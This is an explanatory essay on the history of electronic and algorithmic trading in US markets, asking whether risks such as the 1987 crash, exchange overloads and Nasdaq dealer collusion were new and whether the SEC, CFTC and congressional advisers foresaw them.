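# Were the risks of electronic and algorithmic trading new, and did regulators foresee them?

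## What would count as a new risk, and as a failure to foresee it?

Electronic trading is buying and selling through computer systems that match orders, instead of through people on an exchange floor or on the telephone. It spread through American securities markets from the 1970s onward, and computer programs later took over many of the decisions about what to trade and when. Share prices crashed in October 1987. On 6 May 2010 they collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. On 1 August 2012 faulty software cost the brokerage firm Knight Capital 460 million dollars. After each event, people argued about whether computers had created a new danger and whether the authorities should have foreseen it. Answering these questions requires some understanding of how a market works and fixed meanings for "new" and "foreseen".

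### The order book

Most electronic exchanges keep a limit order book for each share, which lists the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell and the number of shares at each price. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) reports an estimate that more than half of the world's financial markets use such books. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order sets no price and trades immediately with the waiting orders. The highest waiting offer to buy is the bid, the lowest waiting offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Orders at better prices trade first, and orders at the same price trade oldest first.

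Take an invented share with an ask of $20.02 and the waiting buy orders below. Somebody sends a market order to sell 2,500 shares.

| Buyers' price | Shares wanted | Shares sold here | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 300 | 300 | $6,000 |
| $19.99 | 500 | 500 | $9,995 |
| $19.95 | 400 | 400 | $7,980 |
| $19.80 | 800 | 800 | $15,840 |
| $19.50 | 1,000 | 500 | $9,750 |

The seller receives $49,565, or about $19.83 a share. The bid has dropped from $20.00 to $19.50 and the spread has widened from 2 cents to 52, although there has been no news about the company. A limit order at $19.95 would have lowered the bid less. It would have sold 1,200 shares, and the other 1,300 would have stayed in the book as the new lowest ask. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) describes the reverse case, in which a large order to buy Microsoft shares uses up the waiting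 offers and its unfilled remainder becomes the new bid.

Now suppose another investor has left a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell at the market price if the share falls to $19.60. The trade at $19.50 triggers the order, and the resulting sale pushes the price lower still, which may trigger another stop-loss order. In a cascade like this, a fall in price sets off automatic selling, which causes a further fall. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, treated such a chain reaction as a possible reason why some shares fell much further than others that day.

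### Liquidity and the people who supply it

Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell at once without moving the price far. Nobody can observe it directly, as CFTC and SEC staff pointed out, so they judged it by the spread, trading volume and depth, which is the quantity of orders waiting at each price. Volume is the least reliable of these measures because trading can be very heavy while the order book is emptying.

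Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread. In the example, a market maker who buys 1,000 shares at $20.00 and sells them at $20.02 makes $20. If the price drops 50 cents before the sale, the market maker loses about $500. A market maker who expects a fall therefore has good reason to bid lower or stop bidding.

The old New York Stock Exchange countered this temptation by giving a single dealer in each share, the specialist, the sole right to make the market in it. In return, the specialist had to keep trading orderly, if necessary by buying for the specialist's own account. By 2010 firms trading their own money by computer had largely replaced specialists, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), which invited public comment on how share trading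 had changed. Those firms had neither the specialists' privileges nor their duties.

Trading obligations did not guarantee unlimited liquidity in older markets. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed after the 1987 crash, wrote of an "illusion of liquidity" because investors planned as though the market could absorb any amount of selling, when it could absorb only the limited selling of ordinary days. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) made a related point about computerised trading, which it said had improved liquidity in normal conditions, though some types might make periods of stress worse.

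### Index futures, arbitrage and two regulators

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. A stock index future is a futures contract on a whole portfolio, such as the shares in the Standard & Poor's 500 index. One such trade can take the place of hundreds of share purchases, and it is faster and cheaper. The Task Force estimated that, by the late 1980s, the shares represented by a typical day's futures trading in Chicago were worth about twice as much as the shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange.

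Arbitrage keeps the two prices close together. Suppose the index stands at 300, Treasury bills pay 6 per cent a year, dividends come to 3 per cent, and the contract has three months left. Holding the shares instead of bills costs a net 3 per cent a year, or 0.75 per cent for the quarter, so the future should trade near 302.25. If heavy selling drives it down to 299, an arbitrageur can buy the future, sell the shares and secure about 3.25 points, whatever the market does next. When many people make this trade, the two prices move back into line. Their trades also move the selling from Chicago to New York, where shareholders may not know why prices are falling.

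The arbitrageur's two trades fall under different authorities. The SEC oversees shares and options on them, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. *CFTC and SEC* (2000), a study by the GAO, Congress's audit office, traces this awkward division to 1974, when Congress widened the legal meaning of "commodity" to include securities, gave the CFTC exclusive power over futures, and left the SEC's existing powers in place. The agencies soon clashed over futures on mortgage-backed certificates. They settled the dispute in 1981 with the Shad-Johnson accord, which Congress wrote into law in January 1983. The accord gave the CFTC authority over futures on indexes that were broad and hard to manipulate, gave the SEC a veto over new index futures, and banned futures on single shares. In 2000 the agencies agreed to supervise single-share futures jointly, while the CFTC kept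 broad index futures.

The Task Force thought that shares, index futures and options were "in fact one market", although the law divided them between two agencies. This division matters a good deal for judging foresight, because each agency was directly responsible for only half of a mechanism that ran through both jurisdictions.

### Four kinds of computerised trading

In electronic trading, a computer at the trading venue matches the orders, even if people typed all of them. Program trading, the computer-assisted practice at issue in the 1980s, is the simultaneous purchase or sale of a basket of shares. Index arbitrage was one use of it. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, size, price or routing of orders. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading by firms that hold positions for seconds or less and depend on speed.

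High-frequency trading is hard to define precisely. American law had no definition of it as of June 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. SEC staff explained in that report that part of the difficulty is that other computerised traders produce the same outward signs, such as bursts of cancelled orders, so public data cannot cleanly separate the groups. Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market vary widely for that reason.

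The transitions overlapped. In 1975, when Congress called for a national market system, manual floors still dominated share trading. By 1987 institutions were sending baskets of orders to the New York floor through an automated system called DOT. New SEC rules in 1996 and 2005 encouraged competition among electronic venues, and in October 2006 the New York Stock Exchange opened its quotations to fully automated trading. In January 2010 the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said in her *Statement on Market Structure Concept Release Before the Commission Open Meeting* (2010) that the speed of trading had gone from seconds to milliseconds to microseconds.

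### New in kind, or known but faster or larger

A harm can be old in one respect and new in another, so it helps to separate its trigger, its mechanism, and its speed and scale. The trigger is the event that starts the harm, and the mechanism is the chain of causes that leads from the trigger to a loss. Speed and scale are how quickly that chain runs and how large the losses are. A harm is new in kind if its mechanism had not occurred in markets before. If the mechanism had occurred before, but more slowly or on a smaller scale, the harm is a known one that has become faster or larger. A new trigger does not by itself make a harm new in kind, since a software bug and a false rumour can start the same run of selling.

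The SEC drew much the same line in its 2010 release, where it wrote that many of the fast trading firms' strategies were "not new" but that the technology was. Its example was order anticipation, in which a trader detects that somebody is buying in bulk, buys first, and sells to the bulk buyer at a higher price. A 2003 treatise had already described the practice. The SEC asked whether fast machines allowed more of it than before, and whether it had become harder to profit from because so many firms owned such machines.

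Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law Versus Murphy's Law*, turned the same idea into a rule of thumb by adding to Murphy's law that things go wrong "faster and bigger when computers are involved". *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the financial system* repeats the addition. The quip isn't evidence about any particular failure, but it amounts to a guess that most will be known kinds of failure, only faster or larger.

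Whether a risk counts as new also depends on how specifically one describes its mechanism. "Too many people tried to sell at once" fits nearly every crash in history, so no risk would count as new, while a description that includes the firm, the program and the minute fits only one afternoon, so every risk would. The description should have just enough detail to show which safeguard would have interrupted the chain of events.

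Speed complicates the test because some safeguards depend on a person noticing that something is odd. When trading is too fast for people to do that, a known mechanism operates without one of its usual safeguards. One could fairly call that a difference in kind. It counts here as known but faster because the chain of causes is the same, although the missing safeguard is often the most important fact about the case.

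### Five levels of foresight

Regulators can know about a danger to very different degrees. For any given harm, on any given date, the level of foresight is one of these:

1. Silent: the regulator has published nothing about the danger.
2. Asking about it: the regulator has raised it as a question, for instance in a request for comment.
3. Describing the mechanism: the regulator has set out how the trigger would lead to the loss.
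4. Estimating its size: the regulator has put a figure on how far, how fast or how often.
5. Having a rule in force: firms must already obey a rule that the regulator aimed at the danger.

One document can reach different levels for different risks. In its 2010 release, the SEC only asked whether the volume of messages from automated systems threatened the exchanges' operations. For "momentum ignition", it described the steps: a trader takes a position, sends orders to provoke other traders' algorithms or trigger stop-loss orders, and profits from the price move. It did not quantify either risk. On the same day, the SEC proposed the market access rule, which would require brokers to check orders automatically before they reached an exchange. Because a proposal is not binding, the SEC had not yet reached the fifth level.

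A regulator also does not always reach the levels in order. It can have a rule in force without having estimated the size of the danger, in which case the rule's limits are partly guesswork. Only the lowest levels count as a failure to foresee. A regulator that described the mechanism but wrote no rule foresaw the harm and failed to act in time, which is a different fault with different remedies.

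### A mistyped order

Suppose an owner of the invented share described earlier wants to sell 250 shares. The best bid is large enough to fill the order at $20.00, but the order mistakenly goes out for 25,000 shares at the market price.

On a trading floor, the order would go to a floor broker. Brokers "worked" large orders, selling them in pieces without revealing the total. After a few sales the price would fall, and the broker would have time to telephone the customer and ask whether they really meant 25,000. The specialist, who had to keep the market orderly, might also slow trading. People would have several chances to catch the error, though they might still miss it. Even in January 2005, the New York Stock Exchange took 10.1 seconds on average to execute a small order that could trade immediately.

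By October 2009 that average was 0.7 seconds, and some exchanges answered orders in less than a thousandth of a second. In an electronic market, the order to sell 25,000 shares would fill all 3,000 shares of bids in the table before the sender could read the confirmation. The only bids left might be stub quotes, which were placeholders, sometimes of one cent, that market makers posted to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price. Some of the remaining 22,000 shares could then sell for a penny each.

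Clerks could make the same error before computers, and a sale larger than the waiting bids already dragged the price down. The sale is now thousands of times faster, and it is larger because nobody interrupts it. The harm is therefore known but faster or larger. Computers can also apply a safeguard that no trading floor had. By 2010 the electronic exchange BATS cancelled any part of a market order that would trade more than 50 cents or 5 per cent, whichever was greater, beyond the best price available when the order arrived. With the bid at $20.00, the cut-off is $19.00, so the order would stop after 3,000 shares. The owner would still have sold 2,750 shares too many, but none for a penny.

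The SEC's proposal of January 2010 listed erroneous orders, whether from computer malfunction or human error, among the risks that brokers should control. This is foresight at the third level, because the proposal named a mechanism but did not estimate how much one bad order could cost. Such errors were familiar enough that an erroneous order was among the first explanations people offered for the flash crash, as the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* recounts. The staff of the CFTC and SEC found no evidence of one.

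### Who predicted what

Anyone can refute the claim that "nobody predicted it" with one old memorandum, or rescue it by asking for a more detailed prediction, since no memorandum will contain the day, the firm and the sum.

Finding that somebody predicted a risk is weak evidence that regulators foresaw it. In 2010, four months before the flash crash, the SEC asked whether the fast firms' orders were "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed". In the next sentence it asked whether those same firms might together produce a relatively stable market, and elsewhere in the release it noted how well share trading had held up in the crisis of 2008. Because the SEC raised both possibilities, its question would have looked apt whatever happened. The question shows that the SEC had the danger in mind, but not how likely the SEC thought it was.

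It also matters who gave the warning. A warning from a professor or a trading firm proves that someone knew of the risk, but not that the regulator did, or that it had reason to single out that warning from the year's others, many of which never came true.

A paper that Knight Capital commissioned some two years before its loss was right that brokers needed automatic checks but wrong about where the trouble would start. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* warned that poorly capitalised brokers were letting electronic traders into the market without enough real-time control over their orders, and it backed the SEC's proposed rule. The danger it described came from outside traders using a weak broker's access, but Knight lost $460 million through its own software.

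## What did regulators expect when trading moved from floors to screens?

Trading moved from floors to screens over nearly forty years. For the first half of that period, the authorities expected mainly benefits, such as faster orders and more competition. Most of the official warnings came after computers failed in the crash of October 1987, and the bluntest came from two offices that advised Congress.

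### From pneumatic tubes to terminals

In the early 1960s a customer who wanted to buy shares gave the order to a salesman, who telephoned his firm's order desk. The desk sent it by telephone or pneumatic tube to the firm's booth on the exchange floor, and a trader carried it to the specialist. If the order could not trade at once, the specialist copied it into a book by hand, according to the SEC's *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (1989).

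Computers took over the steps of a trade one at a time. In 1969 Instinet began to let institutions and brokers trade with each other through terminals, without an exchange. Nasdaq opened in 1971 and showed dealers' prices for unlisted shares on screen. Until then, dealers had published those prices once a day on printed "pink sheets". They still made their trades by telephone. In March 1976 the New York Stock Exchange started DOT, which sent orders from brokers' offices straight to the specialist. DOT at first carried orders of no more than 100 shares. By 1989 it took market orders of up to 30,099 shares, but the specialist still completed the trade.

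People still did most of the trading. In a staff survey of automation, the SEC (1989) estimated that about 93 per cent of the volume in New York-listed shares traded without automatic execution. After two decades, Instinet had less than 3 per cent of the market it served.

In the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975, Congress directed the SEC to help create a national market system, in which technology would link exchanges and dealers and make them compete for orders. Congress left the design to the markets but stated the purposes, including stable markets with "maximum capacity for absorbing trading imbalances without undue price movements". Legislators expected linked markets to absorb shocks, and officials did not look hard at whether the links could also spread them until after the crash of 1987.

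### What the Office of Technology Assessment told Congress

Two House committees later asked how much progress had been made since 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology and had no power over any market, responded in September 1990 with *Electronic Bulls and Bears*.

OTA wrote that some foreign exchanges were trying early versions of fully electronic markets, but that "no one is sure of what the costs, benefits, and risks" would be. It thought there was too little experience to justify forcing any particular technology on American exchanges, and advised running automated markets and dealer markets side by side as an intermediate step. This counts as second-level foresight because OTA asked about a danger.

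OTA was much more specific about the partly automated markets that already existed. It warned that computer-assisted strategies could spread selling from one market to another. If many institutions sold index futures at once, arbitrage would carry the selling to the stock exchange, perhaps faster than specialists could absorb it. OTA counted two days between 1955 and 1982 on which share prices fell more than 4 per cent, and ten between 1982, when stock-index futures began trading, and mid-1990.

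That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least three of the ten days fell in the second half of October 1987. OTA conceded that scholars disagreed about how to define volatility and whether it had increased, and that each side of the debate chose the studies that suited it.

OTA's second warning was about the regulators. Technology had joined shares, futures and options into what OTA called a "seamless web of transactions", while the law still divided them between the SEC and the CFTC. The two agencies disagreed about why share prices fell by 6.9 per cent on 13 October 1989. The SEC concluded that program trading had quickly spread heavy selling from futures to shares, while the CFTC concluded that neither program trading nor large futures sales explained the fall. OTA doubted that agencies that disagreed this much would cooperate reliably in an emergency, but Congress kept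 both.

OTA also worried about whether specialists could handle the growing volume. Average daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange had grown from 16 million shares in 1973 to 162 million in 1989, and trades of 10,000 shares or more had gone from about nine a day in 1961 to more than 3,100. During the October 1987 crash, daily volume reached about 600 million shares, and many specialists ran out of buying power or gave up. The exchanges had since raised their capital requirements, but OTA thought specialists would probably still run short of money on the worst days. It also pointed out that a computer's capacity is easier to expand than a person's.

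Finally, OTA feared a two-tier market. If the exchanges modernised too slowly, large institutions might trade with each other on private electronic systems that small investors could not use, making the public market less fair and less visible.

OTA's advisory panel of academics, exchange officials and securities executives spent a day in Washington attacking the draft's factual errors, unsupported arguments, lack of balance and harsh language, according to WatersTechnology's *OTA's Draft Report On Market Technology Condemned By Irate Exchange Officials*. OTA agreed to revise it. The panel included senior officers of the New York Stock Exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran Nasdaq. They had an obvious interest in a gentler text, but they also knew the markets from the inside and may well have been right about the errors.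 Even so, the published version accuses the markets of often using technology to preserve traditional ways of trading, at times probably at the expense of the market system as a whole.

### Four lawyers and a vacancy

The GAO asked more narrowly whether the machines would work. Its *Futures Markets* (1989) lists four risks of automated trading: processing orders wrongly, having too little capacity, letting in intruders, and breaking down with no backup. The subtitle calls these "New Risks".

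Most of these risks were not new. Clerks had always made mistakes, and fires and storms had interrupted trading before. In the late 1960s, trading volume overwhelmed brokers' paperwork so badly that the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays for part of 1968. Only the risk of intruders was arguably new in kind, since nobody could alter a trading floor's records from a distance.

The CFTC at first saw no need to examine the exchanges' systems, because it thought the exchanges had every reason to build sound ones. It changed its mind during the GAO's review, but the SEC did not. GAO's *Financial Markets* (1991) reported that the SEC office responsible for overseeing the computers of 19 exchanges and clearinghouses had four attorneys and one post for a computer specialist, which was vacant. The SEC argued that hiring its own experts would not be cost-effective when the exchanges could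 commission reviews themselves. The GAO replied that without experts the SEC could not tell a good review from a bad one, and that objection seems hard to answer.

Other countries were no further ahead. GAO's *Global Financial Markets* (1991) looked at 32 exchanges in 13 countries, along with the organisations that settle trades. Of the 46 organisations asked, 21 had a written capacity plan. Only 12 of 42 had ever had an outsider review their capacity planning. None of the foreign regulators GAO visited had inspected a system on site or issued a policy on the subject.

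The SEC's voluntary Automation Review Policy, published on 16 November 1989, asked exchanges to estimate how many orders their systems could handle, test the systems under simulated stress, and hire an independent reviewer every year. In the same document, the SEC praised the exchanges' foresight in planning for growth but also listed what had gone wrong in October 1987, including queues of unprocessed orders, late trade reports, and exchanges asking brokers to stop using the automated systems.

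The SEC's *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations (II)* (1991) eased the scheme for exchanges by accepting reviews from their own internal auditors, but it also asked them to call the SEC at once about any breakdown likely to last 30 minutes or more. The SEC said it might write a rule if the voluntary approach proved inadequate.

### Overloads and outages

The Small Order Execution System, which Nasdaq's dealers introduced in 1985, shows how difficult it was to predict the behaviour of even a small system. It filled small customers' orders automatically at the best price on the screen. Its designers made it stop trading a share whenever the highest bid equalled or exceeded the lowest ask, so that a dealer could correct the prices. In October 1987 the displayed quotations fell so far behind the market that bids and asks overlapped, and the safeguard shut off automatic trading just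 when small investors needed it. Participation was voluntary, and some dealers withdrew from the system.

The NASD then made participation compulsory and penalised withdrawal. On 16 October 1989, after another sharp fall, dealers who could no longer leave changed their quotations at an unprecedented rate. The SEC's preliminary view was that the volume of changes had delayed messages between Nasdaq's computers, so the system filled orders at out-of-date prices. If so, the rules meant to fix the first failure helped to cause the second, and there is no sign that anyone predicted this.

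Other interruptions that autumn came from old dangers. An earthquake in northern California cut the power to the Pacific Stock Exchange in San Francisco, and the SEC allowed four other exchanges to trade its options for two days. On 10 November, six days before the SEC issued its policy, an electrical fire delayed the opening in New York until 10.30. Electronic links made the San Francisco outage easier to handle, because trading could move elsewhere.

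The capacity problem lasted much longer. In 1996 SEC staff advised the NASD to arrange extra capacity for unexpected demand. Four years later its quotation system was too small to handle prices in dollars and cents, according to GAO's *Information Systems* (2001). The shortfall delayed decimal prices by three months in every American securities market, and Nasdaq needed seven more months to convert fully. Officials of a rival trading system told the GAO that it had lost up to $1.5 million a day because it had to honour orders that arrived late through another Nasdaq system. On 28 June 2001 another failure disrupted trading when roughly 30 per cent more users logged on to a Nasdaq system than the 90 or so it was built for, and nobody had updated the software.

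The SEC's supervision was thin throughout. Its inspectors spent an average of seven days at each exchange or clearinghouse over six years, and they could not punish anyone who ignored their advice. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Oversight of SRO Automation* (1998) found that more than half of the outstanding recommendations were over three years old. Both audits still judged that the programme did some good. One exchange, for instance, went from one internal auditor of computer systems to five. SEC officials defended the voluntary approach, saying that technical standards written into a rule could soon go out of date and that amending the rule would probably take much time and effort.

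These overloads were a known problem on a larger scale. On 24 October 1929 the ticker tape that printed share prices ran about four hours late, and investors sold without knowing what their shares were worth. In 1987, as in 1929, orders arrived faster than the system could process them, so reported prices fell out of date and people traded on guesses. From 1989 the SEC was at the third level of foresight, because it had described this mechanism and asked the exchanges to work out the numbers. But its policy was voluntary, and it lacked the power or the will to replace it with binding rules for exchanges until Regulation SCI in 2014.

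### The missing eighths

The most expensive abuse of the period came from how dealers quoted prices, not from broken machines. In the early 1990s share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the smallest possible spread was 12.5 cents. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Without odd eighths, the spread cannot be less than 25 cents, so an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would pay at least $250 in spread instead of $125.

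With many dealers in each share, at least one should have broken the pattern to attract customers with a better price, and the professors suspected that the dealers had an understanding not to. Traders everywhere like round numbers, but that was an unlikely explanation because similar shares on the New York and American exchanges traded at every eighth. A preference for round numbers would also be unlikely to change because of a newspaper article, yet when newspapers reported the findings in late May 1994, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting odd eighths almost at once, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half.

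Government investigators later found that when a dealer narrowed the spread, others had phoned to complain. Dealers had also shown each other better prices on Instinet than they showed the public on Nasdaq, creating the two-tier market OTA had feared. The firms paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. In 1996 the SEC adopted rules requiring dealers to publish those better prices and their customers' better-priced orders.

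Price-fixing among dealers is an old and known harm. Members of the New York exchange openly fixed their commissions from 1792 until 1975. The screen made such an arrangement easier for dealers to enforce, because they could all see at once who had departed from the agreed price.

This case ranks lowest for foresight. Regulators appear to have published nothing about the practice before 1994. OTA looked for collusion in the futures pits, where people shouted their orders, and described Nasdaq's dealers as rivals who competed to offer the best price. Two academics, rather than regulators, found the evidence, which had been in Nasdaq's own quotations all along.

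### Pennies, split markets and the end of the specialist

By 1989 the SEC had excused 11 private trading systems from registering as exchanges, according to WatersTechnology's *Systems Operators And Exchanges At Odds Over Proposed Sec Rule*. Regulation ATS, adopted in December 1998, replaced these case-by-case exemptions with general rules. A private system could register as an exchange, or register as a broker and accept some extra duties. The largest systems had to show their best prices to the public and meet standards for computer capacity that were still voluntary for exchanges.

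The move to decimal prices in 2001 cut the smallest spread on most shares to one cent, so the minimum cost of buying and selling those 1,000 shares dropped to $10. OTA had guessed that finer price steps might narrow spreads to a tenth or a sixteenth of a dollar, which greatly underestimated the drop.

Regulation NMS followed in 2005. Its central rule required trading venues, with some exceptions, to prevent trades at prices worse than the best price displayed elsewhere. The rule protected only quotations that a computer could trade with immediately, so bids on the New York Stock Exchange floor that had to wait for a human response lost their protection. The exchange automated, and orders spread among its competitors. Its share of trading in its own listed companies fell from about 79 per cent in January 2005 to about 25 per cent in October 2009, by the SEC's count. The SEC has since proposed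 scrapping the rule and took comments until August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Takes Extra Time on Clearing Corp Tech Glitches Rules*.

Trading had been split before among New York, the regional exchanges and dealers who traded off the floor, so the harm from splitting it was also known, though it was now larger. The Office of Technology Assessment had described it in 1990, and the SEC had rules in force to keep the markets connected.

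These changes ended the specialists' role. Specialists had accepted their duties in return for the spread and an early look at incoming orders, but decimal prices shrank the spread and automatic execution left no time for the early look. Some specialists had also abused their position, and in 2004 five firms paid about $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of their customers. In 2008 the exchange, with the SEC's approval, replaced specialists with "designated market makers", who had fewer privileges and lighter duties and competed with computerised firms that generally had no such privileges or duties.

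OTA had come close to predicting this. It correctly saw that specialists lacked the capital for a crisis, and it sketched a future in which computers matched most orders. But it assumed that dealers in this new system would step in whenever buyers and sellers were out of balance. Instead, the firms that emerged could trade on ordinary days and leave on bad ones.

### Fears that did not come true

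The Office of Technology Assessment worried that American trading would move to London and Tokyo. In 1989 only 69 per cent of the trading in New York-listed shares took place on the New York exchange, the lowest share up to then. The exchange did later lose most of its business, but only after 2005 and to other American venues. In *Trading Around the Clock* (1990), the office also expected technology to produce a "seamless global market, open 24 hours a day". The exchange planned to be ready for continuous trading by 2000, but in 2009 its main session still closed at four in the afternoon.

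Rule 390 stopped the exchange's member firms from making markets in most of its listed shares away from an exchange. Its defenders argued that competing dealers would reduce liquidity, but spreads kept narrowing after the exchange dropped the rule in 2000. The defenders were still partly right. Once shares were priced in cents, the same orders spread over many more price levels, so fewer shares waited at each one.

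Linked markets also did not make prices permanently more volatile. Index futures and program trading kept growing, yet in 1995 the Standard & Poor's 500 index did not move by 2 per cent on any day. Large falls returned in 1997 and 2008. This pattern fits a risk that appears under stress better than a steady rise in volatility, but counting bad days up to 1990 could not have distinguished between the two.

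In 1990 the GAO warned that an insider could plant a virus in a trading system without detection and threaten the country's ability to trade securities. No publicly known virus or break-in closed an American stock market in the next two decades. The year 2000 changeover also passed without serious trouble, after preparations that occupied much of the SEC's small inspection staff. It is hard to say whether those preparations prevented a failure or the danger was small from the start.

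## Was the 1987 crash foreseen?

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies' shares, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. Investors traded 608 million shares on the New York Stock Exchange that day, nearly twice the previous record. Thirteen days earlier, in a speech in Chicago, the chairman of the SEC had described a scenario in which two computer-assisted trading strategies, portfolio insurance and index arbitrage, together led to a market collapse.

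### Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was a method of limiting a fund's losses by selling shares as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose. Pension funds were prominent customers. Despite the name, no insurer promised to cover losses, so the protection depended on the fund finding buyers in time.

Suppose a pension fund is worth $100 million and its trustees never want it to drop below a floor of $80 million, which leaves a gap of $20 million. In one simple version of the method, the fund keeps three times the gap in shares, so it starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in Treasury bills. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens to the fund when share prices fall twice.

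| | Shares | Bills | Whole fund | Gap above floor | Three times the gap | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Shares fall 10% | 54 | 40 | 94 | 14 | 42 | 12 |
| Shares fall another 10% | 37.8 | 52 | 89.8 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |

After the first fall, the fund must sell $12 million of shares, a fifth of what it began with. The formulas that firms actually sold were based on the mathematics of options and were more complex, but they had much the same result. According to the Brady report, produced by Nicholas Brady's Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, a typical model required a fund to sell more than 20 per cent after a 10 per cent decline.

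The method works only if the fund can sell as prices fall. If shares lost a third of their value before the hypothetical fund sold any, the fund would be at its floor, and any further fall would take it below. After a sudden drop of 22.6 per cent, the fund would be worth $86.4 million, but it would have to sell $27 million of its remaining $46 million in shares at once.

Most portfolio insurers sold index futures instead of shares. At an index level of 260, one futures contract on the Standard & Poor's 500 covered $130,000 of shares, so selling 92 contracts had about the same effect as selling $12 million of shares. One broker estimated that a $20 million trade moved the price by 0.27 per cent in the share market and by 0.04 per cent in futures. Several firms that ran these programmes had authority to trade only futures, not their clients' shares.

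### How the selling reached New York

Index arbitrage carried this selling from Chicago to New York, where arbitrageurs sold whole baskets of shares through the DOT system. Share prices then fell, and the insurers' formulas called for more selling.

This happened on a small scale on Wednesday 14 October. Between 12.15 and 1.15 the Dow dropped 45 points as insurers sold futures and arbitrageurs sold $300 million of shares, almost a quarter of the exchange's volume in that hour.

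People still made the trading decisions. Computers monitored prices and alerted traders to a gap, but generally did not place orders. GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988) describes managers reviewing a program's recommended trades. Some told the GAO that they could not or did not follow them during the crash.

Whether such a loop dies out depends on how far the forced sales move the price. Suppose a 10 per cent fall leads to sales that push prices down another 4 per cent, which leads to sales that push them down another 1.6 per cent, and so on. The falls keep shrinking and add up to about 16.7 per cent. But if a 10 per cent fall leads to sales that push prices down another 10 per cent or more, the loop continues until the sellers run out of shares or somebody else decides to buy. Much of the argument about 1987 is about which of these cases was closer to what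 happened.

### From Wednesday to Monday

The fall began with ordinary bad news. On 14 October the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected, which pushed up interest rates. Congressmen also moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the Dow had lost more than 250 points, roughly 10 per cent.

The Task Force estimated that portfolio insurers managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Even at the lower figure, a 10 per cent fall in prices required them to sell $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion by Friday night, so they began Monday with more than $8 billion still to sell. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares. The New York specialists together had at most $3 billion of buying power.

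On Monday morning so many sell orders were waiting that many specialists did not open trading in their shares for an hour. The published index still used Friday's prices for those shares, so futures looked much cheaper relative to shares than they were. Arbitrageurs sold shares because of this false gap, found they had received far less than they expected, and rushed to buy futures to cover themselves. Prices rose for about an hour.

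From 11.40 the insurers' selling overwhelmed the rally. One institution sold 13 baskets of shares, each worth nearly $100 million, before it stopped at about two o'clock. By then DOT was running so late that many arbitrageurs had stopped too. Futures sank to 20 points below the index. That gap was an apparent profit of $10,000 on every contract, but few people could collect it because they could not be sure of selling the shares. In the last hour and a quarter the Dow lost almost 300 points.

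Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures on Monday, and three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares. These sales were only a small part of the $20 billion to $30 billion that the Task Force estimated the insurers' formulas called for over the whole episode.

### What the exchange and the SEC knew

In 1981 the SEC commented on the proposal for what became the leading index futures contract. According to the GAO, the SEC was worried about low margins (the deposits traders must put down), unwary customers and the difficulty of policing two markets. The GAO does not list a spiral of selling among these dangers. Congress then ordered a joint study by the SEC, the CFTC and the Federal Reserve, which found that splitting the supervision of such similar products had apparently done no significant harm.

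The New York Stock Exchange knew about program trading and portfolio insurance before the 1987 crash. In *October 1987, A Retrospective*, written twenty years later, John Phelan, who had been the exchange's chairman, recalled that its marketing staff heard about growing interest in program trading as early as 1985, on visits to brokers' trading desks. They also found large institutions using portfolio insurance. Phelan commissioned Nicholas Katzenbach, a former attorney general, to study program trading, but the study was not ready until December 1987, two months after the crash. The exchange was also tripling its capacity to 600 million shares a day, but the work was not due to be finished until 1989 or 1990.

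Phelan wrote in his memoir that people who warned about program trading "suffered much verbal abuse". A memoir is weak evidence of what its author foresaw, and this one gives Friday's fall as 88 points when it was 108. It does establish that the exchange knew two years before the crash who was using these strategies, but it is less clear when Phelan began to see them as a danger to the whole market.

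About a year before the crash, on 11 and 12 September 1986, the Dow dropped 120 points, and the SEC's staff spent months reconstructing the trading. Their report of March 1987 concluded that investors had changed their minds about the economy, and that index-related trading had passed this change on to share prices quickly and perhaps made the decline faster. This was a reasonable explanation of those two days, but the danger was growing. The assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987, so the staff had probably studied portfolio insurance at less than a quarter of its later size.

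Another scare came on 23 January 1987, when the Dow fell about 115 points in little more than an hour. Four days later, Representative John Dingell, whose committee oversaw the SEC, wrote to the agency's chairman that program trading was "rapidly destabilizing our capital markets". Charles Cox, then an SEC commissioner, disagreed in a speech, *The Uncertain Future of Market Confidence* (1987). He called rising volatility a myth, noting that the twenty largest one-day percentage moves in the Dow had all happened more than fifty years earlier. He thought a fall without a recovery was "unlikely" because traders would learn that they could make money by buying after a drop.

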